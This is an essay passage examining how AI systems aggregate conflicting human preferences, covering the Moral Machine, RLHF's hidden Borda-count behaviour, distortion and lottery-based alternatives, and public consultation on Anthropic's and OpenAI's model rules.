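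The averaged model has different problems as a compromise. A fair procedure should include the people it affects, but few of the website's users were Otto's age. Compromises also usually give each side something, as when Carla and Dan ski this year and snorkel next year. A car that always saves the younger person gives Otto nothing, however many other factors went into the average.

Awad and colleagues consulted the public for the more practical reason that people won't buy self-driving cars or tolerate them on the roads if they find the cars' ethics unacceptable. The data seem better suited to this purpose. They show roughly what a young, online, mostly male public would object to, and a government can use that information without treating it as moral truth or a binding vote.

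Robinson proposes choosing the method with the least moral risk, meaning the chance of getting things morally wrong and what would be lost if that happened. On social status, this seems to favour the German rule, since ranking the rich above the poor risks a serious wrong and is hard to defend even if most people want it. Age is more difficult, because ignoring it could also be a serious mistake if children do have a stronger claim to be saved. People who disagree about Hanna and Otto will probably disagree about the risks too.

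### What people would want if they knew more

One way to improve the data would be to replace people's clicks with the choices they would make after learning more and thinking harder. John Harsanyi's "true" preferences are of this kind, though he also excluded antisocial ones. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a more ambitious proposal, in which a future AI far more intelligent than people would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be. The AI would act where those wishes agreed. Yudkowsky wanted it to be readier to respect a predicted objection than to act on predicted approval.

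Better information might well change some of the Moral Machine's results. The website told users exactly who everyone was and who would die, while a real car might mistake a short adult for a child. Users who knew about such errors might give age less weight. If they learned that a preference for sparing high-status people correlates with economic inequality, some might decide to ignore status altogether.

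But nobody has made these improved choices. Suppose Otto objects to a rule that favours the young, and the manufacturer replies that he would have accepted it if he were better informed. That may be a reason to think the rule is sensible, but it doesn't mean Otto consented. A surgeon can rely on what an unconscious patient would have agreed to because she can't ask him. If he is awake and refuses the operation, she can't overrule him by predicting that he would agree if he knew more medicine. Robinson raises a related worry about systems that predict the result of a fair procedure instead of carrying it out, and thinks many people would rightly be uneasy about them.

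A defender could say that authority doesn't always need consent, and that Otto would be wrong to refuse a sufficiently good rule. This is close to David Estlund's idea of normative consent. But then the quality of the rule justifies it, and the prediction about Otto is only evidence that the rule is good. Somebody also has to decide what counts as knowing more or thinking better. A philosopher might expect reflection to make people ignore age, while a doctor who has treated many children might expect the opposite.

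Robinson makes a similar point about hypothetical agreement. Drawing on John Rawls, Derek Leben proposed an algorithm for crashes based on what self-interested people would accept if they didn't know who they would be in the crash. This doesn't clearly avoid the disagreement about Hanna and Otto, because people can dispute both what they would choose under those conditions and why that choice should bind them once they know who they are.

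### What later researchers did with the votes

Some of Noothigattu's colleagues applied their method to 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that decides which organisations receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, many of whom answered up to 100 questions. The resulting models predicted their choices about 90 per cent of the time. These people had a direct stake in the decisions and knew the work, so there is more reason to let their answers guide the charity than to let millions of clicks guide a car. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) builds on the same method, and its intended uses include kidney exchanges and assistance for judges.

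Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined how averaging affects minorities. They modelled two groups, each with a single set of weights represented as an arrow. The chance that the groups disagree about a random pair of outcomes is the angle between the arrows divided by 180 degrees. The averaged arrow lies between them but closer to the majority's. By their formulas, a minority of 30 per cent whose arrow is at right angles to the majority's wins about 26 per cent of disputed cases. If the angle is 150 degrees, it wins only about 13 per cent. The same minority would win no disputed cases under a simple majority vote on each one, so averaging gives minorities more influence than majority rule does, but this advantage shrinks as the groups' disagreement grows.

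That assumes everyone reports honestly. Feffer and colleagues found that the majority can pull the average wherever it likes by misreporting its weights. Whenever both groups settle on reports that neither has a reason to change, the majority wins every disputed case. Picking one voter's model at random for each decision would remove the incentive to lie and give the minority its 30 per cent, but Otto's life would then depend on whose model the car drew.

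Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, asked a different question. Instead of choosing a single winner, they wanted to know which options a society can be said to consent to, with the final choice left for later. In their model, voters score every option and also say which ones they find acceptable. An option can then fail for three reasons:

- too few people accept it;
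- it imposes a disproportionate burden on a minority;
- a decisively better option is available, for example one that everybody accepts.

The second reason gives minorities a veto that grows with their size. In the basic version, a group of 30 per cent of voters can block one of 100 policies if all its members find that policy unacceptable and there are at least 71 others that they all prefer. Dong and colleagues favour a version in which the veto gets stronger as fewer people accept the policy. If 70 per cent of voters accept the policy, the group needs only 58 others that all its members prefer, and if 60 per cent do, the group needs 51. A policy that more people reject than accept always fails.

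The researchers tested these rules on weights learned from 137 Moral Machine users, running 60 tests with 100 randomly generated policies each. In every test, the basic minority veto alone allowed some policies that fewer than half the voters accepted. A simple majority requirement allowed none that the basic veto would have blocked, so adding the veto to it gave no extra protection on these data. But with data from a survey about who should get kidneys, the majority requirement in 37 of 60 tests allowed policies that the veto would have blocked. Every Moral Machine test included at least one policy that all 137 voters accepted, and the researchers' full combination of rules kept only such policies.

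The researchers used each voter's weights to infer which policies that voter would find acceptable, for example by counting the highest-scoring ones. That is reasonable for testing a voting rule, but the voters hadn't accepted anything themselves, so it would be a poor basis for telling Otto that he had consented. The researchers also assumed that voters are truthful, and left open how people might exploit the veto.

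The veto protects minorities using preferences alone, whereas the unanimity rule in the Prude and Lewd example failed to protect either man's reading. But the strength of this protection depends on the minority's size. Suppose wheelchair users make up one per cent of voters and everyone else accepts every policy. Under the version that Dong and colleagues favour, wheelchair users can be sure of blocking only about one per cent of the policies. If ten per cent of the policies would have cars hit wheelchair users first, most of these could survive the veto. Rule 9 would exclude them all, even if Germany had only one wheelchair user.

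## Training AI on human comparisons: an aggregation rule that nobody voted for

The Moral Machine's researchers collected people's choices to learn what they thought, while AI companies collect similar choices to change how their chatbots behave. The companies' usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the company trains the model to give more answers like the ones they chose. People disagree about which answers are better, so RLHF has to combine conflicting views and therefore contains an aggregation rule, even if nobody at the company thinks of it as one.

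Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a joke about the local mayor, who stammers. The chatbot could joke about the stammer (A), joke gently about the mayor's long speeches (B), or refuse (C). A hundred people rank these answers. Sixty think comedy should spare nobody, and they rank A first, B second and C last. The other forty think it is wrong to mock a disability, so they rank B first, C second and A last.

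### From comparisons to a trained model

The company first collects comparisons by showing a rater a prompt and two answers and recording which one she picks. According to *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024), companies ask raters to choose the output that best meets stated criteria, such as being "helpful". A rater who follows these instructions reports a judgment about what is helpful, which may differ from her own preference, but the training treats judgments and preferences as the same kind of data.

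The company then assumes that every answer has a score r, and that the scores determine how often people prefer one answer to another. The standard formula, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, is

P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))).

If two answers have equal scores, each wins half the time. An answer that leads by one point wins about 73 per cent of the time, and one that leads by two points wins 88 per cent of the time. The formula uses the same scores for all raters and treats disagreement as noise, as if the forty shared the preferences of the sixty but sometimes pressed the wrong button.

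Next, the company fits a reward model, usually a neural network that takes in a prompt and an answer and produces a score. Fitting means adjusting the network to make the sum of

log(1 + e^−(r(preferred) − r(rejected)))

over all the comparisons as small as possible. A comparison adds little to the sum if the preferred answer scores much higher than the rejected one, and a lot if it scores much lower. The fitted model can also score answers that no rater has seen.

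Finally, the company trains the chatbot to give high-scoring answers without drifting too far from the original model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes an ideal case in which the trained chatbot gives answer y with a probability proportional to π₀(y) · e^(βr(y)). Here π₀(y) is the original model's probability of giving y, r(y) is the answer's score, and β is how hard the training pushes towards high scores.

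### Why the majority's second choice wins

Answer A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so it is the Condorcet winner. But suppose the company samples all three pairs equally often and fits the scores.

| Answer | Win rate against A | Win rate against B | Win rate against C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: joke about the stammer | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B: gentle joke | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.31 |
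| C: refusal | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 | −1.24 |

Only differences between scores matter, so the table sets A's score to zero. B gets the highest score. The scores imply that about 58 per cent of raters prefer B to A, but 40 per cent do. No set of scores can match the raters' preferences on all three pairs, and these have the smallest total loss.

If the original chatbot gave each answer a third of the time, training with β = 1 would raise B's share to about 51 per cent, with A at 38 per cent and C at 11. With β = 10, the chatbot would give B about 95 per cent of the time. Strong training can therefore make a chatbot give one answer almost every time, even when that answer's score is only modestly higher than the others.

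The Borda count picks the same winner. With two points for a first place and one for a second, B gets 140 points, A gets 120 and C gets 40. Halpern and colleagues explain why the two methods agree. At the best fit, the formula's predicted average win rate for each answer equals its actual average win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores must rank the answers by average win rate, which is the Borda order. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the key equation in 1929, in a paper about ranking players in tournaments.

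The result assumes that the company knows what share of people prefer each answer in every pair, draws both answers in a pair from the same pool, and can give each answer any score. Real training only approximates these conditions. Even so, An and Du point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) that designers who want to stay neutral about how to combine people's views may be applying the Borda count without meaning to.

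### The forty have no right to this protection

Under this method the forty rarely get the answer they like least, and the sixty get their second choice. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring answers with broad, moderate acceptance over answers that divide people. Critics say this rewards blandness. The result here looks like a reasonable compromise, but the forty can't rely on getting it.

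If 70 raters had ranked A first and only 30 had held the minority's view, A's average win rate would have been 0.7 and B's 0.65, so the chatbot would have learned to joke about the stammer. With these two rankings, the minority loses its protection once the majority passes two-thirds. The minority also loses its protection if the company leaves refusals out of the comparisons, because B then faces only A and loses by 60 to 40. A right against the majority would not depend on the minority's size or on whether anyone had generated a refusal.

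The mayor is in an even weaker position because he isn't one of the raters, so the fitted scores reflect his interests only to the extent that raters care about them. If he has a claim against a company whose product mocks his disability on request, that claim is just as strong when 70 raters enjoy the joke as when 60 do.

### What else changes the winner

Dropping the refusal reverses the order of A and B, although nobody has changed their mind about either. This violates the independence condition in Arrow's theorem. Adding near-copies of an answer can also reverse the order. Suppose the chatbot produces four slightly reworded jokes about the stammer, and raters are evenly split between any two of them. Each version has an average win rate of 0.54, while B's falls to 0.52 because it now has more rivals that beat it. Language models routinely produce rewordings like these. Halpern and colleagues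 report a remedy that gives an answer less weight the more similar answers there are, but someone has to decide when two answers count as similar.

The company can also change the aggregation rule by cleaning its data. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers replace a split among raters with the majority's choice before they fit the scores. The 60–40 split between A and B then becomes a win for A. This turns the method into the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many pairwise majority votes they win. A wins two, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first. The chatbot would switch from the gentle joke to the one about the stammer, even if the engineer thought she was only removing noise.

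More surprisingly, a reward model can violate the Pareto condition, which requires an answer that everyone prefers to another to score higher. The condition always holds if every answer can have its own score, but a real reward model has to score millions of answers with the same adjustable parameters. Suppose a crude model can only reward length or penalise it, and all raters prefer a 90-word answer to a 100-word one, and either of those to a 10-word one. Rewarding length gets two of the three comparisons right and gives the smallest loss, so the 100-word answer scores higher than the 90-word one, even though every rater prefers the 90-word answer.

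Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, when scores are a weighted sum of fixed features, a broad class of fitting methods can override a preference that all raters share. Later work extended the result to more flexible models. The proof shows only that such cases exist. Raters are rarely unanimous, but a method that can override them when they are gives weaker assurances than any ordinary voting rule.

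### How much satisfaction can training lose?

Like a ranking, a single comparison doesn't show how strongly someone prefers an answer. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much satisfaction can be lost as a result. It assumes that each answer would give each person a level of satisfaction between 0 and 1. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio between the highest average satisfaction any chatbot could achieve and the average achieved under that method. A distortion of 1 means that the method always achieves the highest possible average, while a distortion of 3 means that people may get only a third of it.

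Gölz and colleagues let satisfaction scores differ from person to person, and assume that someone comparing x with y picks x with probability 1 / (1 + e^−η(u(x) − u(y))), where u is that person's score for an answer and η measures how reliably people pick the answer they prefer. At η = 5, a person who scores one answer 1 and the other 0 picks the better one 99.3 per cent of the time. If the gap is 0.1, she picks it 62 per cent of the time. The first gap is ten times as large but moves her choices only about four times as far from an even split, so comparisons understate strong preferences.

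Suppose 19 out of 100 people would get a satisfaction of 1 from answer x and 0 from answer y, while the other 81 would get 0.1 from y and 0 from x. At η = 5, y wins about 50.5 per cent of the comparisons, even though average satisfaction would be 0.19 with x and only 0.081 with y. A developer who sees only how many comparisons each answer won can't tell this group from one in which nearly everyone is indifferent.

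If each person contributes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) · (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η),

which is about 2.5 at η = 5 and about 5 at η = 10. With no limit on how far the chatbot may drift from the original model, the distortion of RLHF is at most the square of this figure, or about 6.4 at η = 5. For large η it can be at least about η, roughly twice the minimum.

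With a limit on drift, RLHF's worst-case distortion grows exponentially with η. In Gölz and colleagues' example, most people love answer c, slightly like a and get nothing from b, while a tiny minority likes only b. Nearly all the comparisons involve c. The minority's votes for b over c give b a slightly better record than a, so b gets a higher score. But the original model almost never produces c, and the limit prevents training from changing that. Training can only shift the chatbot between a and b, and it shifts to b, which hardly anyone wants. If the company also pairs answers unevenly for comparison, the distortion has no upper bound.

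These figures are worst cases, not measurements of any actual chatbot. The exponential result also requires the compared answers to come from a very different mix than the original model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the worst case is when the two mixes are the same. An average can also hide poor results for one group, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines distortion for separate groups.

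The benchmark is also open to dispute. If some of the sixty enjoy the joke more because it humiliates the mayor, that extra enjoyment raises the average. John Harsanyi would have excluded it as malicious, but a measure of distortion counts it in full.

Asking people for slightly more would help recover the missing information. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each person are enough to identify the types of people and how common each type is. A developer could then aim for something other than the highest average, such as an answer that leaves nobody very dissatisfied, but would still have to decide which aim was right.

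### Letting a lottery choose

One proposed replacement for the Borda count is a maximal lottery, which assigns each answer a probability instead of picking one winner. A lottery is maximal if, when a random rater compares an answer drawn from it with one drawn from any other lottery, the rater is at least as likely to prefer the first. When there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always picks it. When there is a majority cycle, it divides the probability among the answers in the cycle. If William Riker's three blocs in the 1956 House had been the same size, the two versions of the school bill and no bill would each have had a one-in-three chance.

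Nash learning from human feedback trains a chatbot towards such a lottery by making it compete against versions of itself, without first reducing everyone's choices to one score. Gölz and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee lower distortion than Nash learning does, even when there is a limit on how far the chatbot can drift in training.

In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) tried both approaches on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They asked it to name a favourite colour and trained it on 2,048 comparisons from an invented population. Three in five members ranked blue over red over green, and the rest ranked red over green over blue, the same pattern as the hundred raters' rankings. RLHF made the model nearly always say red, the majority's second choice, while the lottery-based method made it nearly always say blue. When the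 researchers removed green, both methods produced blue. With cyclical preferences, the lottery-based model named each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on green by chance.

The experiment used one-word answers and imaginary raters, so it confirms the mathematics but is weak evidence of how a large chatbot would behave. Maura-Rivero and colleagues count blue as the better result because a majority prefers it. But applied to the mayor's request, the same method would produce the joke about the stammer every time. The sixty would regain the power they have under majority rule, and the forty would get their last choice. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the majority should decide this matter, which the comparisons can't show.

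### Changing who the raters are

Other reformers keep the aggregation rule but change who rates the answers. Companies tend to use whichever raters they can easily hire. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, borrowed the lottery used to pick members of citizens' assemblies. They started with 1,394 raters from PRISM, a public dataset that records people's ratings of chatbot answers along with their age, religion, education and other details.

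In one version, the lottery drew a panel of 145 raters who roughly matched the US adult population on seven characteristics, and the researchers trained only on the panel's comparisons. In the other, they kept every rater but weighted each by the chance of being drawn, so a retiree from a group with few members in the pool would count for more than one of many similar students.

To test the results, Sana and colleagues used 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped to write. They generated 3,000 questions from these and had another AI model, GPT-5.2, rank the answers. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the panel version beat ordinary training on the whole pool in 61.8 per cent of comparisons (95 per cent confidence interval 60.2 to 63.4). The weighted version won 52.0 per cent (50.6 to 53.4).

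The choice of raters made a difference, at least by this measure, but the weighted version's advantage was slight. The panel result came from a single draw, and only 56 of the panel's 145 members were from the US part of the study. An AI judge may also be biased. Sana and colleagues caution that matching a population's demographics is only part of democratic legitimacy.

A representative panel also doesn't necessarily help minorities. If the true split over the mayor were 70 to 30 and the original pool had too many people from the smaller group, correcting the pool would change the winner from B to A. This would remove an advantage the smaller group had no claim to as voters, along with any protection it happened to give the mayor.

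### How much do people differ?

The choice of aggregation rule matters little if people mostly want the same things from AI. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, studied 1,500 answers from PRISM's survey, which covered 75 countries. Respondents had described in a few sentences how an AI model should always behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent. Kindness and helpfulness came next at 23 per cent, followed by usefulness and politeness at 22 per cent each.

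People who asked for truth often meant different things by it. Some wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted to hear every side of a question and decide for themselves, and some wanted facts that others find offensive. A reward model trained on comparisons would record only which answer each person picked.

People disagreed on other matters. About 15 per cent mentioned whether AI should seem human. Of these, 57 per cent wanted it to, 33 per cent didn't and the rest had mixed feelings. About 11 per cent mentioned restrictions on what AI may say, with 65 per cent of them in favour and 23 per cent against. Many respondents also attached conditions, for example that the model should avoid abusive language unless a user asks for it, and a choice between two answers can't record such conditions.

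These figures probably make people look more divided than they are. Someone who didn't mention politeness in a 40-word answer may not object to it, so low percentages mostly show different priorities. Only about 5 per cent of respondents rejected human-like behaviour. The respondents were English-speaking online workers, and the dataset dates from 2024, when people had less experience of chatbots. Two people who categorised the same answers agreed only moderately. Still, the conflict over restrictions seems real, and it is the kind of disagreement the hundred raters have about the mayor.

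### A different model for each person

If people want different things, a company could train its model to learn each user's preferences instead of combining them. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that this would serve minorities better without making anyone else worse off. She compares the usual approach to making shoes in only one size, and cites gains of 15 to 30 per cent over ordinary models on a set of personalised tasks.

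For many requests she seems clearly right. If one person likes short explanations and another likes long ones, an average length may please neither, and giving each what they want leaves nobody worse off. No vote is necessary, just as the five neighbours in the courtyard don't vote on what each has for breakfast.

The mayor's case is different. A personalised chatbot would give the sixty the joke about the stammer and the forty the gentle one. Each rater would get their favourite answer, but the forty objected to anyone mocking the mayor, not to reading the joke themselves. Personalisation ignores that objection, as Ronald Dworkin's filter would, because the objection is an external preference. Ignoring it may be proper when the forty merely dislike other people's humour, but not when they are speaking up for someone whom the joke will hurt and who may hear it at the next council meeting.

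Gârbacea accepts that there must be limits and proposes "bounded personalization", in which some safety constraints apply to everyone. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale similarly describe "personalisation within bounds", which lets users adjust a model as long as it doesn't break a community's rules or values. Halpern and colleagues also mention the worry that a model which adapts to each user may reinforce what she already believes. This could affect other people too, through how she votes.

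Personalisation therefore lets people settle many questions individually. The remaining questions are mostly about harm to others, and people can't settle those separately because one person's setting determines what happens to another. They need a shared limit, and 60 per cent of the raters would choose one that doesn't protect the mayor.

### Can social choice theory pick the rule?

Conitzer and colleagues argue that social choice theory should guide decisions about who gives feedback, what form it takes and how companies combine it. They expect this to make AI systems fairer, more accurate on factual questions and more widely accepted. Their case against carrying on as before is convincing, because a company that doesn't know about the Borda count, near-copies and majority labels will choose among them by accident rather than deliberately.

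The theory is less helpful for choosing a rule. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 voters rank three options, here called X, Y and Z. Four voters rank them XYZ, four XZY, nine YZX, four ZXY and two ZYX. The Borda count picks Z. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and recounts, picks X. Ranked pairs, which breaks a majority cycle at its narrowest margin, picks Y. A maximal lottery would choose Y with probability 7/11, X with 3/11 and Z with 1/11, so the Borda winner is the least likely to be chosen.

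Theorists can say exactly which conditions each rule meets, but deciding which conditions matter most for a chatbot requires a view about fairness, and people disagree about fairness. The other two benefits, accuracy and wide acceptance, are also limited. Adding raters improves accuracy only under conditions like those of the jury theorem. Wide acceptance of a chatbot would not show that its makers had any authority to set its rules. Schuster and Kilov raise a similar objection about political legitimacy.

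Baum and Slavkovik argued in 2025 that aggregation only moves the moral choice elsewhere. The example of the hundred raters supports much of this. Even when their rankings stay the same, the chatbot learns to give the gentle joke or the joke about the stammer depending on whether the company includes refusals, how many rewordings it samples and whether it replaces split votes with the majority's choice. The raters had no say in these decisions, so the company can't escape responsibility for the result by saying that the public chose it.

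The raters still have some influence, because the refusal would have won under every one of these rules if all hundred had put it first. Choosing a general rule can also be better than deciding each case as it comes up. A company that picks the rule before it knows which answers will win has less opportunity to favour its own opinions, and outsiders can examine the rule if the company publishes it. But to protect the mayor's claim whatever the raters prefer, the company has to exclude answer A before it counts anything, and give a reason for the exclusion that doesn't depend on the count.

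## Public input into AI constitutions: what does consultation authorise?

A company can put a rule in its chatbot's constitution against joking about the mayor's stammer, however many raters enjoy the joke. Company staff usually write these constitutions, but in 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked members of the public to help write one, and in 2025 OpenAI consulted the public about its rules. About a thousand people took part in each exercise, and each company decided what to do with their answers.

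Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, uses written principles in two stages. First, the model generates an answer, a criticism of it based on one of the principles, and a revised answer. The company then trains the model on the revised answers. Second, the model compares pairs of answers using a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and the company uses these comparisons, along with comparisons made by people, to train a reward model. Replacing the principles therefore changes the model's behaviour without anyone having to rate thousands of answers again.

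### How a thousand Americans helped to write a constitution

Anthropic ran the 2023 exercise with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that thought public input was crucial if AI was going to shape how people work and communicate. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes the aim as exploring how democratic processes can influence AI development.

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 people to match the US adult population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which the company didn't track. The researchers turned away anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. In March 2023 only 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT, so the filter may have excluded a good part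 of the public.

The participants used Polis, an online platform where people agree, disagree or pass on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, including "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities" and one that the AI should protect free speech even when it encountered offensive content. Each participant had to vote on 30 statements before adding any. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

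The researchers removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, which left 275. Some of these deletions required judgment, though most sound harmless. The researchers dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because their model had no way to report anything. An AI agent with access to email can report illegal activity, so deleting the statement today would settle a real moral disagreement before anyone voted on it.

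### A score for agreement between groups

The researchers could have kept the statements with the most votes. They instead used a score called group-aware consensus, which rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. Polis first sorts participants into opinion groups by how they voted. The score of a statement s is then

GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s) × …,

with one factor for each group. Each factor is the estimated probability that a random member of that group agrees with the statement. The score is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if nobody in one of the groups does.

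The 2023 votes produced two groups, one almost twice as large as the other. Suppose the larger group contains 65 per cent of participants. If 88 per cent of each group agree with a statement, its score is 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.77. If 97 per cent of the larger group and 70 per cent of the smaller agree with another statement, about 88 per cent of all participants still agree with it, but its score is only 0.97 × 0.70 = 0.68.

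This difference would have decided which statement was included. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, to make the result comparable to Anthropic's own constitution, which contained 95. That put the cut-off at 0.723. The number of ideas in the developer's document therefore determined how much public agreement a statement needed, and nobody had to defend 0.723 as a fair threshold.

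The threshold was demanding. A statement that everyone in one group supported would still fail if more than about 28 per cent of the other group disagreed or passed on it. If the other group was the smaller one, that would be about a tenth of all participants.

### Editing the result

Two people separately divided the chosen statements into ideas, and three people separately merged similar ones, settling disagreements by discussion. They then turned each statement into a training instruction, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

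Merging affects how much each idea counts, because training gives more weight to an idea that appears several times, much as near-copies of an answer can change which one wins in training on human comparisons. Anthropic's own constitution used the word "harmless" six times. The two constitutions therefore differed in repetition as well as in content. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the editing could have moved the result away from what the participants wanted, and they published the votes and code so that others could check.

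### How the two models differed

About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on presenting all sides of a question, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. It also asked for answers adapted to people with disabilities, which the developer's version did not specifically mention.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The models scored nearly the same on a test of general knowledge (72.3 per cent for the public version and 72.4 for the developer's) and on school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2). On a test of social stereotypes, the public version showed less bias in all nine categories, and the difference was comparatively large for disability.

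Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. On safety, the developer's version scored 22 points and the public version 0, a gap that was only just statistically significant. The paper calls this score "harmlessness" in its text and "harmfulness" in its table, so it is unclear which model did better. A 22-point gap on this scale means that one model wins only about 53 per cent of comparisons.

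The model trained on the public's principles matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well than the other model, by two or three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. People with strong political views may still want a chatbot to stay out of politics, so a model can follow their preferences about AI without matching their political opinions.

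These tests show that the choice of constitution made some difference, but the researchers had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its principles. They also didn't specify how to resolve conflicts between principles, and left those trade-offs to the model.

### What governs Anthropic's models now

The 2023 public constitution never replaced Anthropic's own. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the public exercise to their constitution, on respect for disability rights. The public had this influence because Anthropic chose to adopt the principle. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer constitution that explains the reasons for its guidance and sets a few absolute limits, such as never helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic's staff wrote this document,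 with comments from outside experts.

### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Respondents had to be able to read English but could explain their answers in their own language.

The participants did not read or vote on the Spec. Each saw five to 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt, explained the ranking and rated a list of criteria for a good answer. They could also add their own criteria.

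To compare these rankings with its rules, OpenAI had one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure may overstate how well the Spec matched people's views. The Spec is vague in places, and OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it interpreted the rules. Where the Spec left a question open, the model may have favoured answers that people tend to like.

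OpenAI then looked for changes to the Spec that would reduce the disagreements. In one method, a model proposed new wording and tested whether it improved the match with people's rankings. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether they agreed with the final proposals.

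### What OpenAI adopted, deferred and refused

OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against its safety policy, product plans and risks that the survey couldn't reveal. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) report three of the outcomes.

| Proposal | OpenAI's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State that political content for a broad audience is allowed whatever the topic, politician or party | Adopted | Clarified wording that was open to interpretation |
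| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Refused | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Needed more research and product work on safeguards |

The change OpenAI adopted clarified a permission the Spec already gave. Many participants favoured the two proposals that would have allowed something new, but the company said "no" or "not yet". OpenAI had warned that it was less likely to accept changes to its highest-ranking rules.

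The reason for refusing tailored political content is serious. Someone who ranks answers to a single prompt sees one message to one voter, which may look harmless, and doesn't see the effect of a campaign sending a different message to each of a million voters. But OpenAI could have explained this risk to the participants and asked them again. They might have changed their minds or still thought the benefits were worth the risk.

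### Did the participants authorise anything?

Both exercises provided evidence about what people find acceptable in a chatbot. They also gave participants' wishes fair consideration to some extent, especially in 2023, when every participant could propose statements and vote.

Authorisation is much harder to find. The thousand participants had no mandate from the hundreds of millions of other people who use these systems, and answering a survey doesn't commit anyone to accept the result. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly also had no power to change the law, but the whole electorate voted after it reported, whereas OpenAI left the decision to its own staff.

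A company may not need the public's authority to decide how its own product behaves, any more than a newspaper needs its readers' votes to choose an editorial line. The problem arises when the company describes the public as having more power than it gave them. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) records the invitation as "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" This was roughly true of the experiment, since the researchers trained a model on the rules, but a participant could easily have thought the rules would govern a product.

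OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that mechanisms like collective alignment "help keep humanity in control" of how AI is used and behaves. A survey doesn't give humanity control if the company may reject its results. To give the public control, a company would have to accept decisions it disliked, for instance by letting a citizens' council select the constitution.

Consultation may still create some obligations. A company that asks people to spend an hour explaining their views owes them an honest account of how it used those views. OpenAI partly met this obligation by publishing the data and explaining why it rejected some proposals. It also admits that a heavily automated process may not be legitimate enough, because people find the automated parts harder to interpret.

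### Is Constitutional AI the wrong target?

The philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argued in 2025 that current methods give people no good reason to accept an AI system's answers on controversial moral questions. They considered three methods: collecting large numbers of moral judgments, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Constitutional AI. They looked for an epistemic reason, that the method is likely to find the right answer, and a political reason, that it is a legitimate way to decide for people who disagree. They thought none of the three methods provided either reason.

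Steingrüber and Baum reply that this confuses deciding which norms an AI system should follow with making the system follow them. They treat all three methods as solutions to the second problem. Anthropic can train a model on a constitution written by philosophers, by the public or by its chief executive, and the training works in the same way. An undemocratic choice of norms would then be no objection to Constitutional AI as a training method.

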